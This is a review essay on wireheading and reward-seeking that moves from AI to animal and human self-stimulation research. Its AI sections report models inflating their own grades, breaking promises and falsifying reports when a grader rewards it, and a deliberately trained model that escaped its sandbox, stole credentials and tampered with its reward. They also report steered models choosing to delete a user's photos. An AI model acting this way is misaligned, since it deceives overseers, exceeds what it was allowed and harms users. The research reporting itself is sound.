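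Byrnes imagines a planner with desires and a rather stupid demon who edits them. If the planner expected something to be worth 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the value assigned to whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. Together they form a reward-maximising system, but the planner itself pursues the desires that the demon's edits have left it with.

A planning version of the machine with the lever might read its own wiring diagram and correctly foresee that one press would give a reward of 10, that the lever's value would jump to 5, and that it would then press for ever. But it would judge this plan by the values it has before the press. If it values finished work, it will not press the lever, for the same reason that Hibbard gave for avoiding methamphetamine. Byrnes agrees that wireheading is an attractor, because an agent that has tried it will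 want to do it again. But an agent can understand this without having tried it.

A planner that had learned to value the counter reading would foresee the reading of 10 and press. Byrnes gives several reasons why credit for a reward often goes to something else. One is that learning may mainly credit whatever came slightly before an unexpected reward, in which case the reward signal itself comes too late to be credited.

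Earlier predictors of reward can also prevent an agent from learning to value the reward signal itself. A child learns that eating sweets predicts a certain reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict it too. If sweets already predict a reward of 1 and the reward is 1, the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the idea of brain signals gains no value. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*. Byrnes also suggests, with less confidence, that learning may favour simple sensory features over abstract ideas.

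For these reasons, Byrnes thinks an agent is more likely to have what he calls a weak wireheading drive than a strong one. An agent with the weak drive wants more reward if other things are equal, while one with the strong drive wants nothing else. Almost all people seem to have only the weak drive. Byrnes leaves open whether a robot would want to grab the remote control that delivers its reward.

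Blocking protects an agent only while the first predictor keeps predicting reward. Cohen's agent slips a piece of paper between the camera and the magic box, so that the two predictors give different predictions, and the one based on the camera turns out to be correct. So Cohen and Byrnes disagree partly about whether an agent would run that experiment. An agent that cares about finished work has less reason to run it than one that is already trying to find out what its reward depends on.

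People may also resist wireheading because evolution made them care about real things. If so, an agent that learned only from its own rewards might not resist it. A less capable agent might be satisfied with a video of someone pressing its reward button. A more capable agent would want the real button pressed, and an even more capable one would notice the wire that carries the button's signal.

Byrnes argues that an agent that keeps learning would find the video unrewarding and lose interest. If the agent had come to value the pressing of the real button, it would also have no reason to short-circuit the wire, because that would ruin what it valued. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone leads an agent to short-circuit the wire, but it doesn't show that training would reliably make the agent value the button press rather than a later step in producing the reward.

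### Language models that grade themselves

In the self-grading experiments in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting gave models easy access to their own reward. They used REINFORCE to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds at a time. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news stories in one sentence. An outside measure scored the answers, based on overlap with a reference text in the case of summaries.

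In one condition, the model answered, gave itself a grade between 0 and 1, and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself but received an outside score as its reward. A control condition had no self-grading. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when its own grade was its reward, but its outside score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

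Only part of the inflated grading came from the incentive. On summaries, self-grades exceeded outside scores by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when inflation earned nothing, so controlling the reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, the whole gap was only about 0.20. Inflation also did not always replace the task, since Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades.

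Finding the lever is easy here, because a high grade is an ordinary output that a model can produce on its first attempt. Each time it does, REINFORCE makes high grades more likely, and it would do so even if the network didn't represent what the grades were for. The experiment therefore supports the reply that wireheading doesn't require a policy that cares about reward, but it doesn't show that either model sought reward as such.

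### Reward-seeking that grew during training

To test whether a model seeks reward, experimenters need to separate what earns reward from what its users or developers want, because the two usually coincide in ordinary training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They studied the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training.

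One of their tests concerned quotation marks in computer code, where single and double marks work equally well. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts describing a grader that rewards single marks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers double. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy then uses single marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The team kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might treat them as false or as part of a test.

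They applied the method to four *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved partway through training, from a run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three questions of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The tendency to side with the grader rose from early to late checkpoints. In pairings without the grader, preferences changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, those pairings should have shifted too.

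In a similar test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any of the documents, so the larger change came from learning that honesty would be rewarded. It then kept the promise more often than the early checkpoint did. Training seems to have made the model's honesty depend more on the grader, rather than making the model uniformly less honest. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying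 regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

This is the clearest case of reward-seeking that nobody set out to train. It involves a pretrained language model that then learns from reward across many tasks, a case Turner's original essay had left open. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a habit of tracking the grader helps a model get reward in almost every environment, which is the tie-breaker Turner had mentioned.

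Some of the model's written reasoning is explicit about this. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a case where a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never mentioned it either. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the reward the model earned in training. This suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward and that further training could therefore strengthen it.

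The rise in o3 was clear on short Python tasks and the promise test but mixed on two other coding tests. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. The late checkpoint resembles a robot that steers towards points and has so far earned them by the rules, and doing what a grader rewards in this way isn't wireheading.

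### Reward-seeking that experimenters built in

Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to reward hack. On one question of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's training can't explain the 33-point shift in the original gpt-oss-120b.

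As part of the same check, the team trained three more copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please, but on the other three tests the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team thinks that this copy had learned its role poorly and that the original model already favoured the grader. Changes in the measure are therefore easier to trust than its absolute level.

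Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model trained to exploit systematic biases in *reward models*, the networks used in place of human raters, and to hide that it does so. They built it for people who audit AI systems to practise on. Their work shows that a network can learn such an objective, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

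Anthropic's "Hacker-Opus" is a less artificial case. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that the company trained a large model by reinforcement learning in many of its production environments that were open to cheating. Anthropic considers the model a plausible stand-in for what a real training run might have produced without its efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function.

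The experimenters built in the opportunity to cheat, but the model's behaviour went well beyond the cheating it had done in training. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute summarise a similar finding from an earlier Anthropic study, in which models that learned to reward hack in production coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests.

The machine in the lever example keeps a separate value for each option, so an untried lever stays at 0. A neural network instead uses the same weights for many actions, so reward for one trick can make similar tricks more likely. If a network had learned from past exploits to value ways around the task at 5, it might value a new lever at 5 before ever touching it, provided it recognised the lever as a way around the task. Never having been rewarded for tampering is therefore a weaker safeguard if the agent has often earned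 reward by cheating in other ways.

### Models that can switch off their own state

The experiments so far involve scores, but in *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) let models act on something closer to a bodily state. In 25 open models, they looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates sentences about pain from those about fear, anger and other things. Adding this direction to the activity while a model writes, called *steering*, produces text about worthlessness and failure. The results don't establish that the models feel anything.

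The researchers then gave three steered models from the Qwen 2.5 family a choice of two buttons. In one version, pressing the button labelled as relieving the model's pain actually switched the steering off. They had first retrained the models to stop them from answering that an AI has no pain. If the steered state worked like pain in an animal, the models should have sought relief from it.

When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, the 32-billion-parameter model chose relief less often under pain steering (56% of the time) than under steering in a random direction (81%) or no steering (86%). The high rate without steering suggests that the label alone was enough to attract presses.

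Steering made the model far more willing to choose harmful buttons, but relief wasn't the reason. It chose to delete a user's treasured photos and poems 55% of the time when it was also offered relief for doing so, and 75% of the time when it was offered nothing. After first pressing a harmful button, the two larger models pressed it again less often if the steering had stopped. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this effect was almost as large when the steering had been in a random direction, so it may not reflect satisfaction at getting relief. Further trials with unlabelled off-switches found no relief-seeking at the study's usual steering strength.

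"Pain" may not be the right name for the direction. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a follow-up in which steering again made a model's writing self-deprecating, but none of 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. Tagliabue and colleagues had also found almost no bodily language, though their definition of pain includes shame and grief.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, does report that models try to end bad experiences when they can. Its study covered 56 models, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers also produced inputs they call "euphorics", which raise a model's measured wellbeing. Neither result shows a model seeking control of its own reward, because the researchers supplied the euphorics, and a model that leaves an unpleasant conversation is responding to the conversation, much as people do in the text it learned from.

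In a closer parallel to self-stimulation, Black and Bloom gave two open models 40 steering directions as tools they could apply to themselves. Tagliabue and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that models can use such tools in response to frustrating users. But steering changes a model's state temporarily and does not change its weights. Using a tool to end an unpleasant state would therefore not strengthen the habit of using it in later conversations the way reward does in training.

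## What animals and people do when they control the stimulation

A rat that can press a lever to send current through an electrode in its brain is the closest living equivalent of a machine that can stimulate its own reward. A rat that maximised stimulation would press the lever as fast and for as long as it could, and would turn up the current whenever the equipment allowed. Some rats come close to this, but others stop to eat, hold the current steady or learn to switch it off. Their behaviour depends a lot on where the tip of the electrode lies.

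### From a table top to 2,000 presses an hour

According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), the discovery began with a surgical error. James Olds, a psychologist new to brain surgery, was aiming for a rat's midbrain but put the electrode well forward of it. He then let the rat loose on a table top and switched on the current whenever it entered a particular corner. The rat kept coming back. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a later article for general readers, Olds recalls that it returned sooner after the second stimulation than after the first, and stayed after the third. By rewarding each step in the right direction, he could then bring it to any corner an observer chose.

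Peter Milner built a box with a lever that let rats deliver the current themselves. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews the results. With the current off, a rat pressed the lever by accident about 25 times in the first hour, and no more than about five times an hour after that. With the current on and the electrode in a rewarding spot, it pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. At the best sites, rats learned within a minute or two, after only a couple of accidental presses, much like the machine with a high learning rate. The fastest rats reached 7,000 presses an hour. Each press gave at most half a second of current, and the rat had to release the lever before it could get more.

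In a roughly random sample of 76 points in the midbrain and forebrain, rats sought more stimulation at 36, avoided it at 11, and did neither at the other 29.

The best evidence for maximisation comes from rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger, thirst and sexual behaviour. One rat had access to the pedal for 48 hours. It pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Olds reports that these rats generally kept pressing until they were physically exhausted. In daily one-hour tests, they pressed at a steady rate for months.

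Valenstein and Beer followed a single rat for much longer. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute for 20 days, or about 840,000 presses in total. It must have stopped to eat and drink, because no rat lives for 20 days without water or could stay that active without food. It also had time to do so. At 5,000 presses an hour, a rate that Olds often recorded from the rear of the hypothalamus, its daily total of 42,000 would have taken less than eight and a half hours. Its survival shows that almost unlimited access to stimulation isn't necessarily fatal, though not that the rat ate enough to keep its weight up.

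Rats will also endure pain and do extra work for stimulation. In one of Olds's tests, a rat received three stimulations at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats tolerated stronger foot shocks for stimulation than rats deprived of food for 24 hours tolerated for food. The 1958 review describes the drive for stimulation as "at least twice as strong" as a day's hunger in some cases, while the later article reports that rats accepted four times as much shock. In another experiment, rats pressed one pedal up to 100 times to get access to a second pedal that delivered the current.

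### Sites where rats had enough

By contrast, rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down when they had the pedal for longer. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, in the forebrain, pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, and about 1,000 times when it had it for 24 hours. A satisficer with a daily quota would behave this way. Olds saw the same kind of slowing in every forebrain rat in the 48-hour test, and in none of the hypothalamic rats.

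How much a rat pressed for a given current also depended on the state of its body. At one site, a rat pressed far more when hungry than when full, though only at one setting of the current. At another, a castrated male pressed readily for 15 microamperes while testosterone injections kept its hormone level high, but wouldn't press even for 55 when the level fell. Across 16 rats, the sites where hunger raised the rate of pressing tended to be those where testosterone lowered it, and vice versa. The reward from a fixed current therefore varies. At some sites at least, the electrode seems to act on systems that hunger or hormones strengthen or weaken.

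Even at sites where rats never seem to have enough, other activities compete with the lever. Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, measured how six rats divided their time when the strength of the stimulation and its price both varied. The price was the number of seconds for which the rat had to hold the lever down. Rats worked almost without a break when stimulation was strong and cheap. As it became weaker or dearer, they spent more of their time resting, grooming and exploring. In simplified form, the model that Breton and colleagues fitted is

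T = Rᵃ / (Rᵃ + (P/P₅₀)ᵃ)

T is the share of its time that the rat works, between its usual minimum and maximum. R is the strength of the reward as a fraction of the strongest possible, P is the number of seconds the rat must work for each reward, and P₅₀ is the value of P at which the rat works half the time for the strongest reward. The exponent a determines how sharply the rat responds to a change in R or P. Suppose a is 2 and P₅₀ is 10 seconds. For the strongest reward, the rat works 80% of the time when P is 5 seconds, 50% at 10 seconds and 20% at 20 seconds. If P is 10 seconds and the reward is half as strong, the rat also works 20% of the time.

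An agent that cared only about stimulation would work all the time, however much work each stimulation took, as long as it could still earn some, because resting would bring it none. These rats behaved more like agents that also value rest, and value it more when they have had less of it. R also barely increases above roughly 340 pulses a second, because the stimulated nerve fibres can't keep up with higher frequencies.

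### Did the rats starve themselves?

The story that rats pressed until they died seems to come from experiments that forced them to choose between stimulation and food. In one that Olds describes in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, rats had 45 minutes a day in a box with a food pedal, which was just long enough to eat enough to stay healthy. When the box also contained a pedal for stimulation, they almost stopped eating, and they would have starved "but for the benign intervention of the experimenter". Because this was their only chance to eat each day, they couldn't press first and eat later, as rats with constant access to food can.

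The result also depended on the electrode's location. In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) recount a 1965 experiment in which G. Spies made hungry rats choose repeatedly between food and stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the lateral (outer) hypothalamus preferred stimulation even after long periods without food, while rats with electrodes elsewhere did not.

Rossi and Stutz then tested 16 rats with both food and water. For the water test, each rat could get water for only half an hour a day, by pressing a lever in a box. Once its pressing was steady, the researchers switched on a second lever, which delivered brain stimulation, and left both working for four days. They later repeated the procedure with food. They counted a rat as depriving itself if its pressing for food or water stayed below half the earlier rate on all four days and didn't recover.

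Eight of the 16 rats met this standard. The eight that neglected food were the same eight that neglected water, and they neglected both almost completely. Seven of them had electrodes in the *medial forebrain bundle*, a thick tract of nerve fibres that runs through the lateral hypothalamus. The eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain where fibres of the tract converge. None of the rats that kept eating and drinking had an electrode in the bundle, though three had electrodes close to it.

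The current didn't take away the rats' hunger or thirst. Rossi and Stutz had recorded when each rat stimulated itself, and they later played the same pattern of stimulation back into its brain while only the food or water lever was working. The rats pressed for food and water as usual. They neglected food only when they had to stop working for it to get stimulation. Rossi and Stutz conclude that stimulation was the stronger reward for these rats. The rats that deprived themselves had also pressed faster for stimulation before the tests began, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stimulation site from the effect of the reward's strength.

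A far-sighted maximiser would have eaten, although the rats' self-starvation is often taken as the clearest case of an animal maximising its reward. A rat that spent five of its thirty minutes at the food lever would lose a sixth of the day's stimulation but live to press on many more days. The wireheaded agent that Ring and Orseau described works to stay alive for this reason. The self-depriving rats behaved more like the impatient robot with γ at 0.4, which takes whatever gives the most reward in the next few moments. Their near-starvation is evidence of how strong the reward was and how little the future counted in their choice.

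### Food or stimulation, without hunger

More recent experiments stimulate particular cells instead of all the cells near a wire. Researchers give a mouse's dopamine neurons a light-sensitive protein, so a laser can make them fire. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger that plays a large part in learning from reward.

Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, offered 68 mice a choice between a drop of fatty liquid and a very short burst of this stimulation. The mice were not short of food. Thirteen preferred the stimulation, 27 preferred the fat, and 28 had no clear preference. The stimulation released similar amounts of dopamine in all three groups, but the dopamine response to the cues that announced the two rewards differed. The researchers treat this response as a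 measure of the value the mouse had learned to attach to each reward, and on this reading, mice with much the same reward signal had learned different values.

More of the mice preferred the stimulation when it was stronger. When the researchers gave 27 of them 15 times as many bursts, 14 switched from the fat to the stimulation, six still chose the fat, and seven had already preferred the stimulation.

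Repeating the weaker stimulation didn't have this effect, although an influential theory of addiction predicts that it should. Dopamine normally signals that a reward was better than expected, so once an animal fully expects a drop of fat, the fat stops triggering dopamine. A laser triggers it every time. In the update rule for the machine with the lever, this means the bracket never reaches zero, so the value of the stimulation should keep rising until it exceeds the value of everything else. Pascoli and colleagues gave 29 mice at least 500 more trials over about a month. The dopamine response to the cue did not grow, and the mice that had started without a preference shifted slightly towards the fat. So a reward signal that never fades doesn't always lead to a habit that keeps getting stronger, at least with stimulation this weak.

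### Rats that held the current steady

A maximiser that controls the strength of its own reward should turn it up. Stein and Ray (1959), in *Self-Regulation of Brain-Stimulating Current Intensity in the Rat*, gave rats this control. Pressing either of two levers gave the rat a short burst of stimulation. Each press also changed the current by a small step, up on one lever and down on the other. A rat that always wanted more would have kept to the lever that raised the current.

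The rats moved between the two levers. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, a web page that explains the main result, describes the records of two of the rats, one lasting 360 minutes and the other 240. Five-minute periods with stimulation alternated with five-minute periods without it. Each rat kept the current within a fairly narrow range by switching levers now and then, which Stein and Ray describe as keeping it at a preferred level.

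In 1969, Steiner, Beer and Shaffer recorded the rate at which animals stimulated themselves, then played the same stimulation back to them without their having to work for it. The animals learned to escape from it. A simple maximiser should find this at least as good as stimulation it has to work for. One explanation is that animals stimulate themselves when they are ready for more, whereas played-back stimulation arrives whether or not they are ready. The rats in Rossi and Stutz's experiment also received played-back stimulation, and it did not make them less willing to eat, but they had no way to turn it off.

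In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), Mark Rossi and colleagues trained mice with light-sensitive dopamine neurons to press a lever for five seconds of laser light. They then raised the number of presses needed for each stimulation from one to three and then to five. The four mice in this test pressed more, and the number of stimulations they received stayed about the same. The team suggests that the mice were regulating the rate of stimulation, much as a driver presses harder on the accelerator going uphill to stay at the same speed.

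Four mice are too few to establish that a rate stayed constant, but Pascoli and colleagues saw the same pattern in 124 mice, with stimulation of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) found that mice also kept their cocaine intake steady, by pressing more when each dose required more presses. In the 2026 recordings, the mice took several doses in quick succession, which built up dopamine, and then pressed regularly enough to keep it high.

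This steady rate doesn't amount to a fixed need for stimulation. When the number of presses required rose by five after every stimulation, Rossi and colleagues' mice soon slowed down, so they kept up the rate only while it took few presses. They also pressed less for light at 1 pulse a second than at 10 or 50. A mouse trying to reach a set amount of dopamine activity should have pressed more to make up for weaker stimulation, unless 1 pulse a second was too weak to be worth having. Eight mice had two one-hour sessions about five minutes apart and pressed as much in the second as in the first, so the steady rate didn't seem to come from the kind of fullness that follows a meal.

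### Unpleasant side effects, or a reward that fades

A rat that refuses to turn up the current may still be maximising pleasure, because a stronger current spreads further and may reach areas where stimulation is punishing. Olds estimated that 10 microamperes reached about a quarter of a millimetre below the electrode tip and 55 reached about a millimetre. In the middle of the hypothalamus, where rewarding and punishing areas lie close together, raising the current sometimes made rats press less before they pressed more again. Olds attributed the drop to the current spreading into a punishing area.

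Suppose four settings of the current give rewards of 10, 16, 18 and 19, but have unpleasant effects worth 0, 1, 6 and 14. The net rewards are then 10, 15, 12 and 5. A rat that wanted as much net reward as possible would settle on the second setting and correct any drift away from it, as Stein and Ray's rats did. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the rats had a set point or were maximising a quantity that peaks in the middle.

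There is direct evidence that stimulation can attract and repel at once. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes experiments by Warren Roberts in which animals worked to turn the current on and then worked quickly to turn it off. Some pressed very fast while they were confined to the box, but left as soon as they found a way out.

Turning the current off isn't always a sign of discomfort, though. Atrens, Sinden and Hunt ran four experiments on rats that could start and stop stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus. They concluded that the rats turned it off because the rewarding effect had faded, not because the current had become unpleasant. If so, switching off could be a way of getting more reward. Suppose the first second of stimulation gives 5 units of reward, each further second gives 1, and a one-second pause restores the full effect. Leaving the current on gives little more than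 1 unit per second in the long run, while alternating one second on and one second off gives 2.5.

The same reasoning may also apply to another test by Rossi and colleagues, in which four mice could keep the laser on for as long as they held down a lever. With training, their presses became shorter while the number of presses stayed the same. If more stimulation were always better, the mice should have learned to hold the lever down for longer. Spreading current can't explain the result, because the light acts only on dopamine neurons, whereas a stronger electric current spreads into areas where stimulation is punishing. The researchers took the result as evidence against the idea that the laser gave the mice an immediate pleasure they wanted to prolong, but they couldn't rule out that the mice were seeking a change in dopamine, such as the sharp fall when the laser stops.

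Neither explanation easily accounts for the escape from played-back stimulation, because the animals had set the rate themselves. The timing must have mattered in some way. The animals could still have been maximising something, but not the number of stimulations.

### Mice that have to risk a shock

Animals differ in how much punishment they will accept to keep stimulating themselves. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mice to stimulate their own dopamine neurons by poking their noses into a hole. Then, for three days, every third stimulation came with a half-second foot shock. The mice split into two groups, one that quickly cut down and one that carried on.

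Other laboratories have found the same split, with similar shocks. The table gives the numbers before any further treatment.

| Experiment | Reward | Mice tested | Carried on despite shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, control group | Dopamine stimulation | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Yang and colleagues, second group | Dopamine stimulation | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Yang and colleagues, third group | Dopamine stimulation | 24 | 12 (50%) |
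| Pascoli and colleagues, 2026 | Dopamine stimulation | 124 | 52 (42%) |
| Pascoli and colleagues, 2022 | Cocaine | 35 | 8 (23%) |

The proportions depend on the statistical cutoff between the groups, so small differences between experiments mean little. But in every experimental group, at least half the mice cut back sharply on the stimulation, even though they still had a clear way to get it and knew how to use it.

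Having an alternative also helps animals give up stimulation. In 2026 Pascoli and colleagues offered 27 mice either fat or long stimulation, and all preferred the stimulation. When the stimulation carried a risk of shock, 18 switched to the fat and nine kept choosing the stimulation. Again, the value of the stimulation changed without a change in the reward signal. The shock did not reduce the dopamine that the laser released, but in the mice that switched, it tended to reduce the lead that the cue for stimulation had over the cue for fat.

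Yang and colleagues tested whether the mice that give up when shocked want the stimulation less. They required more and more work for each stimulation until the mouse stopped trying. Both groups stopped at about the same point, and both reacted equally fast to a hot plate, so neither weaker motivation nor greater sensitivity to pain explains why some mice gave up and others persisted. The 2022 cocaine experiment also found no difference in how hard the two groups would work. In Yang and colleagues' mice, the persistent group had taken more stimulation before the shocks began, which the team thinks may point to a stronger habit. In the cocaine experiment, the two groups had taken similar amounts.

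However, the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals detect and respond to threats, was less active during punished sessions in the mice that persisted. When Yang and colleagues used a drug to reduce its activity in the second group, the number of persistent mice rose from 6 to 16 out of 20. When they increased its activity in the third group, the number fell from 12 to 7 out of 24. Neither treatment changed how much the mice stimulated themselves when there was no shock.

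The two groups may therefore differ mainly in how heavily they weigh the shock. If a stimulation is worth 10 and every third one brings a shock worth −24, the average is 10 − 8 = 2 per stimulation, and a maximiser continues. If the shock is worth −36, the average is 10 − 12 = −2, and a maximiser stops. Mice in both groups could be following the same rule with different values for the shock. An animal that stops could therefore still be a maximiser, but stopping does show that something besides the stimulation affects its choice.

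### Patients with electrodes

Doctors put electrodes in human brains only to treat illness, so the evidence on people comes from small numbers of patients, many of them very ill. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* mentions people with severe psychosis, intractable pain and Parkinson's disease, and cancer patients who had been on morphine. Olds calls their reports "often confused" but "repeatedly positive", and writes that patients stimulated themselves and did better than they had on drugs. This is weak evidence, because the article gives no figures and its enthusiastic summary comes from the discoverer of self-stimulation.

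The most famous cases are patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University who began implanting electrodes in people in the 1950s and let a few of them control the current. In the early 1970s, one patient, known as B-19, pressed up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or 500 times an hour, a quarter of the rate that Olds's rat kept up for more than a day. B-19 was taking part in an attempt to change his sexual orientation, so it is hard to know how much he was responding to the current and how much to the expectations of the people in the room.

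In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a case much closer to the popular picture of wireheading. A woman had an electrode in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. At the worst stage she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. Unlike Stein and Ray's rats, she kept trying to make the stimulation stronger, and she tampered with the device to do so. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator away from her, but she soon demanded it back. She could evidently judge the habit by her other goals, as Hibbard judged methamphetamine, but this was not enough to stop her. A single case can't show how often this would happen.

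Surgeons have since placed electrodes in or near the human medial forebrain bundle, the tract that some of Rossi and Stutz's rats gave up food to stimulate, to treat severe depression that had resisted other treatments. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) report in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* that several teams saw a rapid and lasting improvement in many patients. In some cases depression returned soon after the stimulation stopped and lifted again when it resumed. But longer controlled trials have not found a clear difference between real and sham stimulation. These patients receive background stimulation without having to press for each burst, so their treatment is a poor test of what people would do with a lever. At least one patient chose to pause the stimulation, whereas a rat with a well-placed electrode would not be expected to stop for long.

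## Why a reward that drives behaviour need not be pleasure

When a rat presses a lever thousands of times an hour to stimulate its own brain with an electric current, the pressing measures how strongly the current drives the rat to press, not whether the rat enjoys it. To find out whether the rat enjoys it, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on how hard the animal will work.

### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

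One such measure is the taste reactivity test, in which an experimenter puts a liquid straight into an animal's mouth and records its facial expressions. Human babies, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. The animal does nothing to get the liquid, so the test can detect liking even in an animal that wants nothing.

In the 1980s most researchers, including the psychologist Kent Berridge, thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward. Berridge therefore expected drugs that block dopamine to make rats lick their lips less. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts that the drugs did not have this effect. Some rats had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain regions that normally receive most of it. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord,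 yet they still licked their lips normally when sugar solution entered their mouths.

The rats' facial expressions were not simply reflexes, because they still tracked how good a taste was to the rat. Rats of the same kind could learn to gape at a sweet taste after taste-aversion training, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their liking reactions. The rats had instead lost their motivation to seek food.

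Raising dopamine has the opposite effect on effort. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015), a review that builds on work by Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach, rats with more dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, but their liking reactions do not reliably change.

Liking does increase when researchers stimulate small "hedonic hotspots". Peciña and Berridge gave rats a drug that activates opioid receptors, injecting it at many points in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine. According to the summary in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the drug tripled liking reactions to sugar in a hotspot of about one cubic millimetre, reduced them in a similar-sized area further back, and made no difference to them elsewhere. Yet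 injections at every site made the rats eat much more. An experimenter who measured only food intake would have concluded that the drug made food more enjoyable at every site.

The evidence from people mostly supports the same conclusion. Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood* (2012) found no effect on positive mood when healthy volunteers took L-DOPA, a drug the body turns into dopamine. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, however, the same drug increased the pleasure people expected from events they had imagined. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) blocked volunteers' opioid receptors instead. The volunteers got less pleasure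 from erotic pictures, and their brain response fell when the pictures appeared but not while they were anticipating them.

Music doesn't fit neatly with the separation between reward and pleasure. The review *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* describes an experiment by Ferreri and colleagues in which L-DOPA enhanced people's responses to music and a dopamine blocker dampened them. Anticipation may make up an unusually large part of the pleasure of music, but the result still suggests that the separation is less clear in people than in rats tasting sugar.

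Edmund Rolls raises a more general objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025). He argues that evolution should tend to keep wanting and liking together, since genes that specify a goal have to make an animal both work for it and respond to getting it. This is plausible for ordinary life, and many of the clearest separations between wanting and liking do come from drugs, lesions and lasers. But wireheading is also an artificial intervention, so it might break the ordinary link between them.

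None of this proves that a rat feels anything when it licks its lips. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that science can't determine whether animals have feelings. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, replies that nobody is certain about any mind but their own. He puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the measurable reaction rather than the conscious feeling.

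### How addiction can raise wanting alone

Robinson and Berridge built their theory of addiction on this separation in 1993. Repeated, intermittent drug use can *sensitise* the dopamine system in vulnerable people, so it reacts more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. The change can last for years after the person stops. If dopamine produces wanting but not liking, the person will want the drug more and more without enjoying it more.

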